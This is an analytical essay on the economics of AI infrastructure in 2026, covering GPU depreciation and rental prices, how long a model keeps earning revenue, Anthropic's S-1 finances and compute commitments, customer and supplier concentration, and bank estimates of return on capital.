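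Amazon says its Trainium3 chip, which began shipping in early 2026, does 30–40% more work per dollar than Trainium2, which came out about a year earlier. Amazon would have to rent out Trainium2 for 23–29% less to match Trainium3's value, but it has not had to cut the price because Trainium2 has largely sold out.

### What older chips rent for

Nvidia replied to critics in November 2025 that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100 chips from 2020 were still in heavy use and profitable. Nvidia has a commercial interest in buyers believing this. In March 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joked that once the next generation shipped in volume, nobody would take chips of the H100's generation even for free.

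The oldest H100s are about four years old in 2026, and their rent has risen over the year. This supports Nvidia's reply and contradicts Huang's joke.

| Chip | Came to market | Rent per hour before the rise | Rent per hour reported in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | $1.70 | $2.35 |
| B200 | Around the start of 2025 | $2.63 | $5.10 |
| H100 as a share of B200 | | 65% | 46% |

The H100 figures are for one-year contracts and the B200 figures may not be, so the shares are rough. They suggest that the older chip lost value relative to the newer one even as its rent rose. A chip can therefore keep earning for years while losing value relative to what the same money would buy today.

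Rents were falling before the shortage. AWS cut the price of its H100 machines by 44% in June 2025, about two years after introducing them, or roughly 25% a year. That is close to the discount Trainium2 would need. Without a shortage, a fall of about a quarter each year seems a reasonable guess for AI chips. AWS's ordinary computing prices fell more slowly, by 10.5% a year from 2014 to 2016.

An old chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of running it. An eight-chip H100 system draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour each chip uses at most about 13 cents of electricity an hour. An owner who can rent the chip out for $2.35 an hour therefore has no reason to switch it off.

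That changes when a data centre has no power to spare, because an old chip uses power that could run a new one. Nvidia's eight-chip B200 system draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, so the power for one B200 could run 1.4 H100s. At June's rents, the B200 earns $5.10 an hour and the 1.4 H100s earn $3.29. If customers rent the chips for 80% of the year, replacing the H100s brings in about $12,700 more a year. If a B200 costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, paying that off over five years at 10% takes about $13,200 a year, so the swap loses about $500 a year. At the earlier rents, it would have brought in only $1,700 more a year before that expense.

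The evidence therefore suggests that chips, or at least H100s, keep earning for longer than two or three years. It doesn't establish that chips bought in 2026 will earn for six. Their owners paid shortage prices and would still be renting them out in 2031, after the data centres now under construction have opened.

### Required revenue with shorter lives

An owner needs about $38 of revenue a year for each $100 invested if everything lasts six years, the cost of capital is 10% and the cash margin is 60%. The table shows the revenue needed for shorter lives. In the last column, a third of the money goes into a building and power supply that last 30 years.

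| Useful life of the equipment | Revenue a year if everything has that life | Revenue a year if a third of the cost lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $38 | $31 |
| Five years | $44 | $35 |
| Four years | $53 | $41 |
| Three years | $67 | $51 |
| Two years | $96 | $70 |

Shortening the assumed useful life from six years to five adds only a few dollars to the requirement, but shortening it from four to three adds ten or more. Burry's dispute with the hyperscalers is serious because his range falls where the requirement rises fastest.

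Under the last column's assumptions, the $470 billion that Amazon might spend in 2026 and 2027 would require about $165 billion of new yearly revenue if equipment lasts five years, and about $238 billion if it lasts three. Growth of 40% in both 2027 and 2028 would add about $168 billion to AWS's yearly revenue. That would be enough if equipment lasts as long as Amazon assumes, but about $70 billion short if it lasts three years, though some of the spending is unrelated to AWS.

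The formula also assumes that revenue stays level until the equipment dies. If rents fall by a fraction d each year, the revenue needed in the first year becomes:

R = C × (r + d) / [1 − ((1 − d) / (1 + r))^n] / m

With a six-year life and rents that fall by 25% a year, the owner needs to take in $65 in the first year for each $100 invested, compared with $38 if rents stayed level. An owner who takes in $38 in the first year and expects it to continue would recover only $59 of each $100 in present value. Straight-line depreciation hides this problem even when the assumed life is right.

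### A model ages without wearing out

A trained model is a file of numbers, so it does not wear out. It stops earning when customers prefer a better model or find the same ability elsewhere for less. Old chips can still do useful work at a discount, but an old model has to compete with open-weight models that many providers sell at close to the cost of running them.

Estimates of how long a model's lead lasts vary. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about language models, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. Nagle and Yue found a lag of three to six months in 2025. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to twelve months. These estimates are all based on test scores, but customers often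 stay with a model after a rival matches its scores.

Revenue is a better measure of a model's life, and Anthropic's IPO filing gives some evidence. *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) gives the same share for models six months old or less.

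This does not mean that older models stopped earning, because most of the revenue was new. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from models that were more than six months old by the end of September. In the third quarter, models of that age brought in less than $3.4 billion. Their revenue therefore fell by at least 28% in two quarters, and possibly much more, while the company's total revenue more than tripled. Customers who left the older models probably moved mostly to Anthropic's newer ones, as in 2025.

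Training replacement models is therefore a recurring cost, and AWS had no close equivalent. AWS bought new servers too, but a customer whose program ran well on an old server didn't leave just because a rival had a faster one.

Anthropic's revenue growth dropped from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames this partly on a weak run of models. Customers disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus, and OpenAI's competing Astra was impressive. Price cuts and a quiet summer may also have contributed, so this is only a plausible reading. If it's right, a few months of disappointing models were enough to slow a developer's growth sharply, though its revenue still rose.

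Accounting rules also treat chips and model training differently. A hyperscaler's depreciation lags well behind its spending, as AWS's did in 2025, while a developer normally expenses training costs as it incurs them. The same pattern of spending therefore makes a fast-growing developer look less profitable than a hyperscaler, but the developer's accounts don't rely on an assumption about useful lives that critics could dispute.

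### When spending on quality grows with the market

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton showed when a larger market doesn't support more sellers, contrary to what economists usually expect. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. Sutton called such costs exogenous when technology fixes them, as with the price of the smallest efficient factory, and endogenous when firms choose how much to spend to win customers, as with advertising or research.

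In Sutton's simplest model, customers spend a total of S a year with N equal sellers, and each seller earns this much before its fixed costs:

profit before fixed costs = S ÷ N²

Each seller's profit falls with the square of the number of sellers, N, because an extra seller leaves each with a smaller share and also pushes prices down. If the fixed cost is a set amount F, firms enter until profit only just covers it, so N = √(S ÷ F), where S is total spending. Ten times the spending then supports about three times as many sellers.

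The result changes if a firm can win customers by spending more on quality. Let β be the percentage by which a firm must raise its spending to improve quality by 1%. Each firm spends until the next dollar would bring in less than a dollar of profit, and firms enter until nothing is left over. The number of sellers then satisfies:

(N − 1)² ÷ N = β ÷ 2

The number of sellers the market has room for does not depend on its size. With β at about 2.7, that number is three.

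| Customers spend a year | Sellers if the fixed cost stays at $10bn | Sellers if they compete on quality | Each seller's spending on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90bn | 3 | 3 | $10bn |
| $900bn | 9 | 3 | $100bn |

Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Large markets could support many sellers of products that were advertised little, such as salt and sugar, but a few firms dominated even the largest markets for heavily advertised products.

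Training fits the definition of an endogenous sunk cost well. A developer chooses how much to spend on it, can't recover the money, and does it to win customers. Lorica argues that cutting research might improve Anthropic's margins for a while but would give competitors an opening. If Sutton's model applies, developers' training bills will keep rising as long as the market grows. In the three-seller example, each firm spends a third of its revenue on quality at either market size.

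Three things could weaken the race. First, buyers may want different things. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every kind of use, so a developer can survive by being best at one. Second, models may become good enough at some tasks, as they perhaps have at summarizing accident files. Third, competitors may match a firm's quality, which the economic model of the race assumes belongs to that firm alone. If open-weight developers can reach the same level a few months later for much less money, the leader gets less for each dollar it spends and has a reason to spend less.

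Cloud infrastructure companies also competed on quality to some extent, and AWS won customers partly by developing new services. But most of the spending went on capacity that could be filled with paying customers. Companies that only rent out AI chips are even further from Sutton's quality race, because their costs rise with the machine-hours they sell and they depend on Nvidia for quality, as their competitors do. The market therefore has room for many of them, and each has little protection from the others. Sutton's theory implies that a few model developers will survive, but not that they will earn high returns, since in the example they spend their entire profit on keeping up with one another.

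### Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing

Anthropic's accounts are the best available evidence on whether a developer's revenue can outgrow its spending. The company publishes a ratio it calls compute efficiency, revenue divided by spending on computing and infrastructure. In early 2025 it took in about 40 cents of revenue for each dollar of that spending, according to Lorica.

The table combines quarterly figures from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) with totals from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic*. Subtracting one period from another gives the missing quarters.

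| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2bn | $2.3bn | $0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4bn | $2.0bn | $0.68 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0bn | About $3.0bn | $0.67–0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 |

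The ratio covers the computing used to train new models, run experiments and serve customers, but not other costs such as staff and sales. Anthropic has rented nearly all its machines, so its computing costs include the chip owners' depreciation and profit. Sacra points out that the ratio does not establish a gross margin, which would count only the cost of serving customers.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its computing costs, so computing took 58 cents of each revenue dollar. Other expenses came to 45 cents, including about 12 cents for a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion to match employees' donations. The result was an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic's adjusted margin, which excludes the donation charge and the shares it gives employees as pay, also fell, from 19% to 15%, so the donations don't explain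 the whole decline.

Most of the rest came from the price of rented computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. If that capacity had cost a third less, the ratio would have been 2.07, almost the same as in the previous quarter. Adding back the $600 million that Anthropic says it lost to price cuts would raise the ratio only to 1.78.

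The shortage that has kept old H100s earning money for their owners has therefore raised Anthropic's costs. Cheaper long-term capacity could reverse the fall, but Anthropic would have to pay for it even if customer demand falls short. Anthropic is also starting to buy chips for some data centres that others operate, according to Tully. It would then carry the risk that its chips, as well as its models, become outdated early.

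Calculating how much a model earns after serving costs requires the split between serving and research, but the press figures for that split conflict with the filing. An article co-written by Kahn put the cost of serving tokens in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion and the cost of computing for research at $9.7 billion. Together they come to $12.1 billion, more than the $8.945 billion the filing reported for all computing and infrastructure. The amended filing confirms the lower total, which is the nine-month figure of $18.808 billion less $9.863 billion for the third quarter.

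The research figure is larger than the total, so it must include more than computing. It may be the company's whole research budget, including salaries. If the $2.4 billion is right and is mostly computing, about $6.5 billion went to training and research, or 40 cents of each dollar of revenue. That would be close to the one-third of revenue in the three-seller example, but the estimate is too uncertain to support Sutton's model.

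### Does each model repay its own training?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2025 interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that a developer can be a good business even while it reports yearly losses. He suggested treating each model as a separate company. In his example, each model costs ten times as much to train as the last and brings in twice its training cost the following year. The table adds a fourth year in which training spending stops growing.

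| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0.1bn | −$0.1bn |
| 2 | $0.2bn | $1bn | −$0.8bn |
| 3 | $2bn | $10bn | −$8bn |
| 4 | $20bn | $10bn | +$10bn |

Every model brings in twice what it cost, yet the developer loses more each year until spending levels off. A fast-growing cloud provider follows a similar pattern, but its capacity earns money for five years, so it could stop building and still collect cash. The developer has to spend the $10 billion again in the fifth year or lose most of its revenue.

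The example also leaves out the cost of serving customers. If serving takes 40% of revenue, the model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $1.2 billion a year after those costs, or $100 million a month, and the company recovers the training cost in ten months. If customers leave after six months, the company loses $400 million and has to make it up with profit from the next model. The dispute is about whether a model keeps its customers long enough to recover its training cost.

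Experiments and abandoned models make the test harder still, because they don't belong to any product. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that GPT-5 earned less gross profit in its roughly four months as OpenAI's leading model than OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. The company as a whole did worse, spending $34 billion in 2025 and taking in $13.07 billion in revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified.

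Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 is the best evidence for Amodei's view. The company paid for all its computing, including the training of unreleased models, and still made an operating profit. That result doesn't depend on how anyone divides costs between models. Revenue more than doubled that quarter, so it grew faster than research spending could.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and its spending on computing by 78%. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss. In Amodei's account, profits arrive when spending levels off, which hasn't happened. A single quarter with expensive short-term capacity can't settle the argument, but investors should judge a developer by its results as a whole. Treating each model as a separate company would be right only if a developer could stop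 after a profitable model and keep the money. While rivals are a few months behind, a developer that stops will lose the customers who made the model profitable.

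## Who signs the contracts and who keeps the margin

A developer that must keep training models also has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much of its output customers will buy. AWS built ahead of demand too, but it owned its machines and could rent them to thousands of unrelated firms. A developer such as Anthropic mostly rents, so it signs long contracts with a few suppliers and sells to customers who have often committed to buy very little.

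### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic had to disclose its contracts before going public. Its October 2026 prospectus listed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, or up to about $750 billion including chip leases, according to Kahn. An amendment on 10 November put its total commitments at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

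The November total covers more kinds of commitment than the earlier one, so the increase overstates how much Anthropic signed between the two dates. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) notes that the total includes an estimated $451.2 billion of payments on leases that had not started by 30 September. Anthropic can end some of those leases, and others depend on the landlord getting financing or permits. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September, and about half is due by the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

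The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the terms with the three hyperscalers. Willison (2026) quotes the SpaceX terms from SpaceX's filing.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
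| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | For a breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | $1.25bn a month | To May 2029 | On 90 days' notice, which SpaceX can also give |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The SpaceX deal is worth about $45 billion if it runs for the full three years, but Anthropic could leave after paying for 90 days, or about $3.75 billion. Headline totals add both kinds of contract together. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

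### What customers have promised Anthropic

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based fees, and many of its contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic reports the contractually committed part of its future revenue as remaining performance obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that this measure combines money customers have paid in advance with non-cancelable orders that Anthropic has yet to fill.

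These obligations stood at $10.8 billion in June and $13.8 billion in September, according to Sacra. The September figure equals about eleven weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace. AWS's order backlog on the same date was about $578 billion, or roughly three years of its revenue. Even if Anthropic earned all its contracted revenue within a year, that revenue would cover only a fifth of the $70.7 billion that falls due.

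Customers who are free to leave may still stay. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. Most AWS customers in the 2010s could also stop paying at short notice but rarely did. Anthropic is more exposed than AWS was, because AI customers switch far more often and Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

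### What a 20% fall in revenue would do

For each $100 of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $58 on computing and about $33 on everything else, excluding its charge for matching employees' donations. That left a profit of $9.

| Case | Revenue | Computing | Other costs | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $58 | $33 | $9 | 9% |
| Revenue falls 20%, costs stay the same | $80 | $58 | $33 | −$11 | −14% |
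| Revenue and other costs fall 20% | $80 | $58 | $26 | −$4 | −5% |
| Revenue and computing fall 20% | $80 | $46 | $33 | $1 | 1% |

If no cost can change, the lost $20 comes entirely out of profit, and a 9% fall is enough to eliminate it. Anthropic could probably have matched the last row in the third quarter, because about half of its computing came under short-term deals that it could let expire. It will be less able to cut its computing bill as the long contracts start.

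Whether flexible contracts help also depends on why revenue falls. If customers leave, some machines become idle and Anthropic can try to give them up. If it has to cut its prices by 20% but sells the same number of tokens, it still needs every machine, so flexible contracts wouldn't help.

A 20% fall in revenue is a stress test, not a forecast, since Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in its disappointing third quarter. Such a fall is still plausible, because the five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If they moved four-fifths of their work elsewhere, revenue would fall by 20%. Large customers may leave when Anthropic starts competing with them. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Customers may also cut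 back because of cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", Axios reported in June.

Slow growth could hurt Anthropic even if revenue never falls. Its computing payments due in the year after September slightly exceed its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. To keep computing at 58 cents of each revenue dollar, Anthropic would need about $122 billion of revenue in that year, 80% more than the annualized figure. If revenue were only 20% higher, the payments would take 87 cents of each dollar. The comparison is rough because accounting rules may spread some of the payments over later years.

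### Anthropic's reply

Amodei answered the general worry at a conference in December 2025, saying that a developer with too little capacity loses customers to rivals, while one with too much may not earn enough to pay for it. Anthropic therefore plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

That is a sensible rule, but outsiders can't check the forecasts behind it. Also, Amodei was speaking before Anthropic signed its largest contracts. The Google and Amazon deals date from March and April 2026, and AIStockWire counts $245 billion in contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June.

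Anthropic's cash is a stronger defence. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit, about twice the payments due in the following year. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and spent very little of it. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year. The worst case in the table would cost it about $7.5 billion a year on third-quarter revenue, which it could afford for a long time. The danger is the larger payments that follow if growth stalls.

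Anthropic is also trying to make its revenue more predictable. Kahn reports that it offers companies lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. Suppose customers who bring in half of the $100 accept such a deal for a 10% discount. In a good year, Anthropic takes in $95 instead of $100. If all customers' demand then falls by 20%, it takes in $85 instead of $80, because those customers still owe the minimum. The discount works like insurance, lowering revenue by $5 in the good year and raising it by $5 in the bad one.

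These deals have not yet increased the share of revenue under contract. That share fell in the third quarter, when contracted revenue rose by 28% and total revenue rose by 47%. Cloud providers offer similar discounts, but their customers expect to stay for years anyway. An AI customer that expects another developer to release a better model within months has less reason to commit.

### The buyers behind the cloud's order books

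Anthropic's purchase commitments are future sales for its suppliers. AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing, including $730.4 billion from OpenAI and $671.5 billion from Anthropic. Together the two companies account for 89% of the total, and the next largest buyer, Microsoft, accounts for less than 5%.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's percentage share. A market with one buyer scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal buyers scores 100. The buyers in AIStockWire's list score about 4,030, roughly what two and a half equal buyers would score. The list leaves out ordinary cloud customers and the data centres that hyperscalers build for their own use, so it describes new orders and not the whole cloud business.

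Other measures show how much sellers rely on their largest buyers. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an AI-assisted German news report. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives figures for Nebius and CoreWeave, another company that mainly rents out AI chips, but the two companies' filings don't name the customers.

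| Seller | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Signed AI computing contracts | OpenAI: 100% |
| Microsoft | Signed AI computing contracts | OpenAI: about 83% |
| AWS | Order backlog | Anthropic: 19% |
| Nebius | Third-quarter revenue | Largest customer: 33% |
| CoreWeave | Third-quarter revenue | Largest customer: 30% |
| Microsoft | Third-quarter revenue, whole company | OpenAI: 11% |
| Anthropic | Revenue, first nine months | Five largest customers: about 25% |

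AWS's combined exposure to the two developers could be much higher than 19%. AIStockWire puts their contracts with Amazon at $248 billion, which would be 43% of the backlog if all of it counted. That is an upper limit because AIStockWire lists some contracts at their maximum value.

A backlog exaggerates how much a provider depends on a big customer today, because it counts a ten-year commitment in full and leaves out customers who pay as they go. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year, about 6% of AWS's current run rate. The backlog is a better guide to who will use the data centres now under construction, and the hyperscalers depend heavily on two companies to fill those.

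Investors seem to link the value of OpenAI's suppliers to its revenue. On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. The gap arose because OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% that day, Oracle's by 6% and Nvidia's by 3%. Share prices move for many reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

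### When a supplier's investment comes back as revenue

Some of these buyers are partly owned by the companies that sell to them. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic notes that convert into shares, and it has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon has also agreed to a credit line that opens as it delivers computing capacity. The Deep Feed (2026), a news digest, puts Google's planned investment at up to $40 billion and Amazon's at up to $25 billion, both tied to milestones.

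Suppose a cloud provider invests $100 in a developer, which spends it all on computing that costs the provider $65 to supply. The provider reports $100 of revenue and $35 of profit. In cash, it has paid out $165 and received $100, so it has spent a net $65 and owns some of the developer's shares. The return on that $65 depends on what the developer does with the computing.

If the developer sells its output for $150, it can pay for next year's computing with its customers' money. In that case the investment was harmless, because it worked like a loan to a new business and the provider's revenue reflected real demand. If the developer sells its output for only $30, it can't buy another $100 of computing unless someone invests again. The provider's accounts showed $100 of demand when outside customers wanted only $30 worth, and a provider that built more data centres on that evidence would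 have built too many.

So far Anthropic looks more like the harmless case. Its revenue exceeded its whole computing bill in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and its operations brought in cash. The planned investments are also much smaller than the contracts. Google's $40 billion would cover about a third of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, and Amazon's $25 billion would cover less than a quarter of the minimum payments to Amazon.

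OpenAI is harder to judge. It paid Microsoft $10 billion in a quarter when its own revenue was at most about $12.5 billion, if the reported $50 billion run rate is right. That left little for its other suppliers and staff, so it probably relied on investors to pay some of its bills. Much of that money comes from investors who don't sell computing, so it isn't all circular. But the suppliers' revenue still depends on those investors' willingness to keep funding OpenAI, as well as on customers.

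The larger problem with owning part of a customer is that losses on the investment and on sales to the customer come together. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon's stake in it would lose value, orders in Amazon's backlog would be at risk, and Amazon would have to find other customers for the machines. Amazon also has little formal power to prevent that. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

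### Morgan Stanley's estimates of return

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $58 of every $100 it earned in the third quarter on computing. If its suppliers had the same 35% operating margin as AWS in 2025, they made about $20 of profit on that money, roughly twice what Anthropic kept.

李 summarises Morgan Stanley's estimates of the return on invested capital for three ways of earning money from one gigawatt of AI computing capacity.

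| Business | Yearly revenue | Return on invested capital |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler that rents out Nvidia GB300 chips | $23.0bn | 31% |
| Developer that sells model output from its own machines | $30.4bn | 46% |
| Developer that sells model output from rented machines | $40.5bn | 25% |

In the second case, the bank puts after-tax profit at $17.9 billion, which implies about $39 billion of capital. That is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion for a one-gigawatt campus.

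If the hyperscaler needs the same capital, a 31% return means about $12 billion of after-tax profit on $23 billion of revenue, or 52 cents per dollar. AWS made 35 cents per dollar before tax in 2025. The estimate must therefore be based on well-filled machines, today's rents and small overheads. Rents fell by about a quarter a year before the shortage. With a 20% tax rate and no change in costs, one fall of that size would cut the return from 31% to about 19%, and a second to about 10%.

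The 46% return leaves little room for training. Revenue exceeds after-tax profit by only $12.5 billion, which must first cover tax, power and depreciation. Anthropic may have spent about 40% of its revenue on computing for training and research in the first half of 2026, though that figure is uncertain. If a developer with its own machines spent the same share on top of the bank's costs, its return would fall to about 21%.

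The 25% return assumes a realistic level of sales. A developer that pays $23 billion for a gigawatt and earns $40.5 billion takes in $1.76 for each dollar it spends on computing, close to the $1.72 Anthropic took in during the third quarter. A developer that rents its machines needs much less capital than one that buys them, though 李 gives no capital figure for this case. With less capital, a modest change in profit changes the percentage return a lot. If the developer earned $30.4 billion from the same gigawatt, as in the second case, it would have $7.4 billion left after paying for the machines, instead of $17.5 billion.

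Morgan Stanley has an interest in these results. Rijo reports that it and Goldman Sachs led the 22 banks that underwrote Anthropic's share sale, selling the shares to investors for a fee. The bank's ranking doesn't favour Anthropic, since developers that rent their machines come last. But all three returns are well above the 10–14% that the UK regulator estimated investors require from cloud businesses, which suits a bank that is selling AI shares. The estimates are much more useful for comparing the businesses at today's prices than for judging what an investment made now will earn over its life.

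### More sellers of models

High returns last only if something keeps competitors out. The cloud market became concentrated in a few suppliers in the 2010s, while the market for model output has so far become less concentrated. Du calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for companies that sell model output.

| First quarter of | Index | Equivalent number of equal-sized sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
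| 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

The index fell by 54% in three years. OpenAI's market share dropped from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. The combined share of the four largest sellers fell from about 95% to 81%.

Du's three datasets record the prices and features of models, not sales, so the basis for the market shares is unclear. Du is probably right that OpenAI is losing share, because surveys of companies show the same. Du's label for the 2026 market, "moderately concentrated", is out of date. The US merger guidelines of 2023 lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and this market is still above it.

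The fall is also slowing. The index lost 1,343 points in the first year, 925 in the second and 204 in the third. If it settles near 2,000, the market will be about as concentrated as one with five equal sellers, which is not far from the cloud market's concentration. The UK regulator's market shares for AWS, Microsoft and Google imply a cloud index between about 1,800 and 3,300.

Even with similar concentration, the AI market may not be as profitable as cloud computing, because the barriers that protected the large cloud providers look weaker in AI. DeepSeek's rise suggests that a new AI developer can win customers much faster than a new cloud provider could, even in a market with few sellers.

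### The layer closest to the cloud of the 2010s

Companies that only rent out AI chips own the same kind of assets as AWS did, but they have few customers and few other services to keep those customers from leaving. A customer that provides a third of revenue also has a strong bargaining position when its contract comes up for renewal.

Anthropic's customers look more like AWS's. More than 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and about 40 million smaller ones brought in 26% of revenue. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But Anthropic has to keep replacing its product, owns few of its machines, and can't count on its customers to stay.

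Hyperscalers that sell both computing and other companies' models to their existing customers come closest to the cloud precedent. They own the machines, spread them across many firms whose data they already hold, and can replace a model that falls behind. Developers also pay to train the models that the hyperscalers resell. The hyperscalers' weak point is that two developers have ordered new capacity on a scale that no AWS customer approached in the 2010s. Anthropic has committed to minimum payments to Amazon, but Amazon can count on them only as long as Anthropic can pay.
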